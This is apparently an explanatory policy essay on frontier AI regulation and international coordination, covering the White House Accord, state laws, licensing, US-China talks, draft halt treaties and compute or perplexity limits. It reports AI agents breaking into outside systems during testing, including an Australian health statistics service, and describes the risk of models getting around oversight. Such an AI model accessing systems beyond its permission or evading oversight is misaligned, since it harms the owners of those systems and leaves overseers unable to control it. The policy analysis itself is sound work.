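A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Leading companies agreed to the resulting framework in August (Fortune, 2026), but the administration has kept it secret, including the thresholds. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models qualify or whether a developer has skipped the process. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, but it is hard to see why the public can't know which models went through them.

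The White House Accord covers more than the order. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and it allows for later legislation. The commitments are voluntary (Free Press Journal, *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

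The Accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will set up internal monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor on the last day, even if no one had yet examined a model. Still, the Accord brings in auditors a year before Illinois can require them.

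Even a thorough test can miss some of a model's abilities. Anderljung and Korinek recall that researchers had been using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone found that telling it to think step by step improved its answers. A regulator that had tested GPT-3 before release would have underestimated it. This is a reason to test models again after release and to leave a margin for undiscovered abilities.

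### Licences and the power to block a model

Test results are of limited use if nobody can act on them. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what the US government could have done if the Commerce Department had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They wanted a regulator that could license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. For the riskiest models, the developer would have to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable.

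A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a power to block puts it on the regulator. Suppose that, after testing, a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model because it hasn't shown that the model is safe. If the regulator has only a power to block, it has to make the case against the model, and a court may not be persuaded by a 20% chance. Licensing is better protection when tests are poor and mistakes are catastrophic. But a slow or understaffed regulator would also hold up every harmless model.

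Anthropic's June 2026 proposal falls somewhere in between. It would require outside evaluation of the most powerful models and let the government block or deter the release of any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies these rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could act on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Under the proposal, Congress could override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal itself.

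In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as the model for regulating AI, since aircraft are also useful machines that can kill many people if badly designed. Government staff could test AI systems, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators to do it. Amodei says Anthropic previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thinks "the risks are clearly here". He also wants protections against officials who might use the power to reward friends.

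AI is only partly comparable to aviation. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 Max in 2019, after two crashes, because they knew where every aircraft was. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so any effective decision to restrict it has to come before release. AI can also cause harm before release, unlike aircraft, which do their damage in flight. OpenAI's agents caused the July incident while the company was still testing them, so a power to block releases would not have stopped it.

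Some regulators outside the United States can already block AI systems. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. China's rules work more like a licence. Under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers the main chatbots. The rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so much of the checking is political. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory would therefore not need approval under these measures to build a system able to take over its own research and use it internally.

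### Limits on automated AI research

None of the rules in the table limits automated AI research. SB 53 comes closest, requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. California might learn that a company's AI systems have taken over most of its research, but the act gives the state no power to slow that research.

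Amodei would go further. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for a federal law, which he called an early outline:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. They must accept embedded evaluators, the outside teams that Anthropic agreed in September to admit.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

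Anthropic's June proposal already contained most of the first two. The last two are a bigger change, because they restrict how fast a company may advance even if all its models pass their tests. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other voluntary steps towards the principles.

A speed limit on automated research would reduce the risk of losing control by giving people time to understand each generation of AI before it builds the next. Regulators could cap the computing power that AI agents may use for research. Companies already track compute, so inspectors could measure it, but progress could still speed up under the cap if the agents found more efficient methods. Regulators could also require human approval for each major change to how a model is trained. That addresses the danger more directly,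 but people may approve changes they don't understand, and they would have many to review because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code.

It is also hard to say where the limit should begin. A programmer who accepts suggestions from an AI system is clearly within it, and a company where AI agents choose, run and interpret every experiment is clearly beyond it, but most frontier developers are now somewhere in between. A law that applied only to full recursive self-improvement would take effect very late, and one that applied earlier would restrict tools that researchers use every day.

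### What the rules have changed so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so they have had little time to change anything. California's legislators wrote in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. The law's first effect was therefore to stop companies from abandoning this practice. The frameworks that companies published in 2025 aren't evidence that the law works, because they came out before it took effect.

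Europe offers slightly better evidence. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The companies that signed accepted more detailed duties than they had written for themselves, although signing doesn't prove that any model became safer. Protection of model weights would be a good test of both the Californian and European laws, because companies did very badly on it when only their promises to the White House applied, and both laws now require them to address it.

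The laws have had a clearer effect on each other. New York moved its law towards California's, and Illinois followed the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. Congress could still override the state laws. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatened lawsuits against states over their AI laws.

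### Congress after the midterms

In September 2026 the Senate had several serious proposals and no agreement on any of them. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A narrower measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

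The most ambitious negotiations were over a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The bill's effect on safety would depend on how willing the secretary is to use these powers. If a future secretary never used them, the states would lose their own AI laws and get very little in return.

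These talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Trump announced the Accord. Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it.

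Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Most bills still need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A federal law will therefore probably need Republican support, and the bills by Hawley and Kennedy suggest that some is available. The Accord could make that support harder to get, since opponents of a law can say that the companies are already hiring auditors.

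In an October poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). We can't tell from these answers which rules people would accept, or what they would give up for them. Transformer found that AI did not seem to determine how people voted in November, except in some local races and ballot measures.

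## What forms can international coordination take?

A federal law could bind every developer that operates in the United States, but it would have little power over a Chinese laboratory that doesn't. Governments could coordinate to address this in many ways, from a hotline between two capitals to a single laboratory they all share. The options differ mainly in how much a government has to give up. Governments have agreed to several of the less demanding options, but to none that would slow a frontier developer down.

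### Incident channels and official talks

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was training and evaluating internally got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Australia is a US ally, but if the model had got into a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

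An incident channel could help with that decision. Each government names people the other can reach quickly, so that the government whose model has gone wrong can explain what happened before the other retaliates. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the term broadly, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ABC News described the ministry's one-page statement as "light on details" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In the statement, the ministry also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

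By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A government can also pass on only what it knows. State laws may not have required OpenAI to report the July break-ins, so officials in Washington might learn about an American accident from Beijing. A government that had launched a real attack would also have good reason to call it an accident. Logs of what the model did would make the explanation more convincing, but developers may not want a rival country to see them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

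The dialogue was slow to start. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

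Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The most specific result was an agreement on military AI, which Bessent described the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it, one requiring that humans be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation" start without a human being involved. An officer who approved an air campaign but left AI to choose hundreds of targets would comply with the second version but not the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

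The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but lists no specific AI commitments. The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

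Even the stronger version of the military promise would not address automated AI research or accidents during a company's own tests. The channel and the dialogue are still worth having because they require little of either country. If the two countries are in a game of trust, regular talks could also give each some evidence that the other takes the risk seriously.

They are unlikely to produce much more soon. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the underlying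 reason is that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

### Agreeing on the facts

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may struggle to agree on anything else. A government that thinks the danger is small won't slow down just because its rival promises to, but better evidence might change its mind.

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists from many countries assess the published research on climate change. The report by Bengio and colleagues does something similar for AI. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on civilian AI, without recommending policies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing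 the members.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss policy. The General Assembly scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments that take part don't have to adopt any rules.

The panel can't make developers hand over data, so it has to work largely from what they publish, which may leave out their most worrying results. Even when governments agree on the facts, they may disagree about what to do. The IPCC has helped produce wide agreement that people are warming the planet, but governments still argue about who should cut emissions.

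Unlike the panel, the UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member state. On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed its ambassadors on the risks of AI, ABC News reports. But the briefing created no obligations, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision.

### Summit declarations and a binding convention

A declaration can attract wide support because signing one commits a country to little. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, signed the New Delhi Declaration at an AI summit in February 2026. MeriTalk contrasts this with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. The United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration, but the New Delhi text suits the Trump administration better because it emphasises innovation and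 voluntary, industry-led measures. Security is one of its seven "pillars", alongside topics such as AI for science and worker training.

The New Delhi Declaration isn't binding, so it doesn't require signatories to test models, report accidents or block releases. Summits can still have indirect effects. For example, AI companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.

Legally binding agreements aren't necessarily stricter than voluntary ones. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed that month, but the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. Those countries must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks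 and give people a way to complain. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's rules or address the risks in some other suitable way.

The treaty doesn't cover national defence, lets countries exempt national security, and leaves out most research and development on systems not yet in use. It could help someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm, but it would do little to restrain a developer whose AI agents were building their own successors.

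In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would likely have its headquarters in Shanghai. It would mostly coordinate rules and help other countries, especially poorer ones, develop and use AI. It would not oblige members to hold back their most advanced AI developers. China also wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

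### Common tests and standards

Two government laboratories can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they asked it questions in different languages or gave it different tools. A network of testing institutes tries to fix this by running the same tests, comparing the results and working out why they differ. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan but not China, first met as such a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

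The institutes can make each other's results more credible, which would greatly help governments that later wanted to rely on them. But the network cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and no member has to act on a bad result.

Once experts agree on a good test, they can write it down as a standard. The International Organization for Standardization has published more than 24,500 standards, which national standards bodies vote on. Standards are normally voluntary, so they work best when customers insist on them. Trager and colleagues give the example of certified wood, which can sell for more because buyers can be more confident that it comes from well-managed forests. Protecting a chatbot's weights from theft is less likely to persuade customers to pay more for it, so governments have to put pressure on developers to take precautions like that.

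### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would supply it through trade. Their proposed International AI Organization would work like this:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. In the version they sketch, every country must license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. They suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
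2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. A data centre could no longer rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.
3. The organisation audits the country, looking at both its laws and its ability to enforce them. If the country passes, the organisation certifies it. It does not certify individual companies.
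4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
5. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is costly, so each member would rather leave it to the others. If the bans are already in each member's law, punishment happens automatically, and a member that repeals them risks losing its own certification. But this also makes the agreement more fragile, because if one large market leaves, others could follow.

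The plan borrows from two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

| | Aviation (ICAO) | Shipping (IMO) | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it audits | How governments oversee aviation safety | Whether governments meet shipping standards | Governments' AI laws and regulators |
| Who enforces the rules | National aviation authorities | Countries that control the ports | Countries that control imports and exports |
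| Cost of failing | Other countries can ban the country's airlines | Its ships face delay, detention or refusal of entry | Its AI products lose foreign markets, and it may lose access to chips |
| How easily others can tell what to block | Easily, since every aircraft has a known operator | Easily, since every ship has a registered flag | Often with difficulty, since AI used to design a product may leave no trace |

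The aviation system has a good safety record. There were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, so ICAO is responsible for only part of the improvement in safety.

A third model for the plan, the Financial Action Task Force, offers more direct evidence of how governments respond to pressure. It sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which suggests that governments will change their laws to avoid being shut out of markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

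AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft is. A government could block an uncertified company's website, but a customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The import ban would therefore work better against AI services than against ordinary goods made with AI's help. The export ban on chips would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical objects that only one owner can have at a time.

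The plan handles trade secrets fairly well because national regulators would deal with their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to look inside a frontier model. But good standards sometimes depend on the same secrets. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. A model that once needed 10^24 operations now needs 10^23, and the threshold should fall accordingly. The US government could recommend a lower threshold without giving the reason, but other countries might suspect it of trying to hold back their companies.

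A bigger problem is that the threat of exclusion is weakest against the countries that matter most. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and many would probably decide that the loss was too great. China could rely on its huge domestic market. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests diverge on AI, whereas the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Their plan also doesn't cover military AI. Certification therefore seems better suited to extending an agreement between the United States and China to other countries than to producing one.

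A smaller club of friendly countries could start sooner and share secrets more freely, but countries outside the club would be less likely to accept its standards. There are already signs of this. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in November 2026 about an agreement between the United States and nine other countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

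### Treaties with limits, and joint development

Certified countries could keep racing as long as every model met the minimum standards. A treaty with limits would restrict what countries may build, for example by capping training compute or banning runaway automated research, as in Kokotajlo's Plan A. This would address the race most directly, but each side would need a way to check on the other. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. Inspectors of an AI treaty would have a harder job because they would have to check the most advanced countries, which have the most to hide.

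Joint development would end the race by leaving only one team in it. In the simplest version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a lone team chooses full safety because it has no competitors. The model assumes that full safety is achievable, which nobody has shown for superintelligence. The result also depends on every other project stopping, because a joint laboratory would just be another competitor if governments kept their national ones.

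In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium would therefore need the same limits and inspections as a treaty. Its members would also have to agree on who runs the laboratory, who may use what it builds and how to share the profits.

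Supporters of joint development often point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. But CERN has never needed a monopoly, and a country that built a rival collider would gain little military advantage from it. A country in an AI consortium might gain a great deal by bringing its scientists home and using what they had learned to start a secret project.

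Governments could instead set up a joint laboratory that does only safety research. Trager and colleagues note that it could study risks that companies have little commercial reason to investigate. It would not require a moratorium, so a few willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States and China to agree on limits. The participating countries would have to decide what to publish, since some safety techniques also make AI systems more useful and could speed up the race.

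## How would an agreement to limit frontier AI work, and could it be verified?

A treaty to limit frontier AI would have to specify what it limits. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty built around a worldwide cap on the compute anyone could use to train a model. Two later designs are much more detailed. One would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, while the other would let progress continue more slowly under joint supervision.

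### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty for the halt. The treaty would use the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher had argued for. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model had reached that level, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count. The parties would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

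The main rules are these:

1. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but could give them no more than 10^23 operations of further training.
2. Governments would find the AI chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
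3. Governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list.
4. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. They would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed they could disrupt the offending project by other means.

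The treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would bar anyone from training a new model at that scale. California's safety law covers models starting at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would track and inspect. Other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal binding just those two countries would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

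The Council could act only by consensus, which would make the limits hard to loosen under political pressure but also hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it. The Council would also approve inspections of suspicious sites, called challenge inspections, so on a plain reading of the draft, either country could block one on its own territory. The other could still watch the site with satellites and spies.

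Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. The halt might last for decades, because Scher and colleagues would lift it only after alignment researchers had shown for years that they could solve the problems they face. They accept that no government is ready to sign, and propose building up to the treaty in stages.

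### A delay until 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents Kokotajlo's Plan A as a detailed scenario. In that scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China. The group recommends Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, gives the timetable. AI would advance rapidly under joint regulation in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause at AIs about as capable as human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment, and then deploy millions of these AIs. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit anyone from building them.

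Plan A relies on each country being able to see what the other is doing. Both governments would know how all large-scale compute was being used, and people outside the AI companies could find out how models are trained. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would also gain access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up.

This openness should make the plan easier to reverse. If the deal collapsed, both countries could resume racing from similar positions, so neither would need to break it early for fear of being left behind. One commenter reads *AI 2040 Plan A* as anticipating an eventual collapse. The delay would then be worthwhile only if alignment research had advanced further than AI capabilities in the meantime. Both countries would also have far more chips and better AI than when they signed, so they could race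 faster than before.

Friedman thinks the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse, and that a deal preserving a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can't settle that dispute, because the dispute is about who gains from an agreement even when both sides keep it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would make compute visible but not how they would make decisions. For example, someone would have to decide whether a model had reached genius level, and the country that owned the model would have an interest in saying it hadn't. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does include a decision procedure, but either country can block a decision.

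Plan A also discusses a full shutdown, called Plan S, which is one of several options covered in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The case for a fuller shutdown rests largely on how much warning the world would get if a country broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running, and they concede that this might let a violator move quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Plan A would probably give the least warning, because a violator would already have genius-level AI and the chips to run it. But scrapping the chips would also take away AI services that people already use, which makes it the hardest of the three approaches to persuade voters to accept.

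### How long would illegal training take?

A limit on unmonitored chips is useful only if it makes illegal training very slow. The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

The largest cluster that could escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' treaty has 16 H100s, and it would take about four years to do 10^24 operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. When Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training, they assume 50% utilisation, meaning that a chip achieves half its top speed in practice. At that rate, the cluster does 16 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10^15, operations per second, so 10^24 operations would take 126 million seconds.

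| Limit in the draft treaty | Operations | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training requires approval | 10^22 | 15 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 5 months |
| Ban on training a new model | 10^24 | 4 years |

H100s are about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, which could roughly halve these times.

The chip limit therefore protects the highest threshold well and the others poorly. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the rule on approval in about two weeks and the limit for existing models in five months. The second breach is a bigger worry, because a cheater could start from a capable open-weight model.

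Sixteen of these clusters working together would reach 10^24 in three months, and the chips would have cost about $8 million in 2025. This would be illegal, because the draft counts networked chips as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Hiding a run at California's threshold of 10^26 would be much harder. Finishing it within a year would take about 6,400 H100s, which would have cost roughly $200 million at the same price. The chips alone would draw about 4.5 megawatts. An intelligence agency could notice that, though many ordinary industrial buildings use as much.

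### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

These times hold only if training methods stay the same, but the methods keep getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects similar estimates, in which the compute required halves every eight months or efficiency rises threefold or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the evidence points to a gain of several times a year, possibly ten times or more, but with very wide uncertainty.

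The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match a model that requires 10^24 operations today.

| Years from now | If efficiency triples every year | If efficiency rises tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 15 days |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 35 hours |

The ceiling for new models would weaken in the same way. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today after a little over four years. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, that would happen after two years.

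Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but not for long. To cancel out a threefold annual gain, they would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those unacceptable even if it were possible. The United States and China would also both have to agree to each cut.

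This is their main reason for restricting research, which they call "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Those enforcing a treaty might have little warning of the next such invention.

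Research restrictions would have to cover more than algorithms, since Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. The draft treaty also covers methods for choosing and generating data, but these are harder to separate from ordinary work. For example, a company that cleans up medical records for a hospital might produce excellent training data without meaning to.

### Limiting ability instead of compute

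Governments or companies could avoid the erosion problem by limiting how capable a model is, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare the capability of developers' models and set common limits. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*.

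A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gives the correct token probability p, its error on that token is −ln(p). The average error over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

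*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit and stay on the safe side of it until they had better ways to understand and monitor what models do.

OpenAI also published its scores for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. Models would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the older pace but would take about seven weeks at the recent one, so an agreement that took a year to negotiate would probably come too late for this limit.

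Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thinks the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

The most serious problem with a loss limit is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

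Kaplan also thinks a developer could cheat, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite even though it might be brilliant at everything else. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it would sometimes be unclear whether an unusual training method was a trick.

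Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

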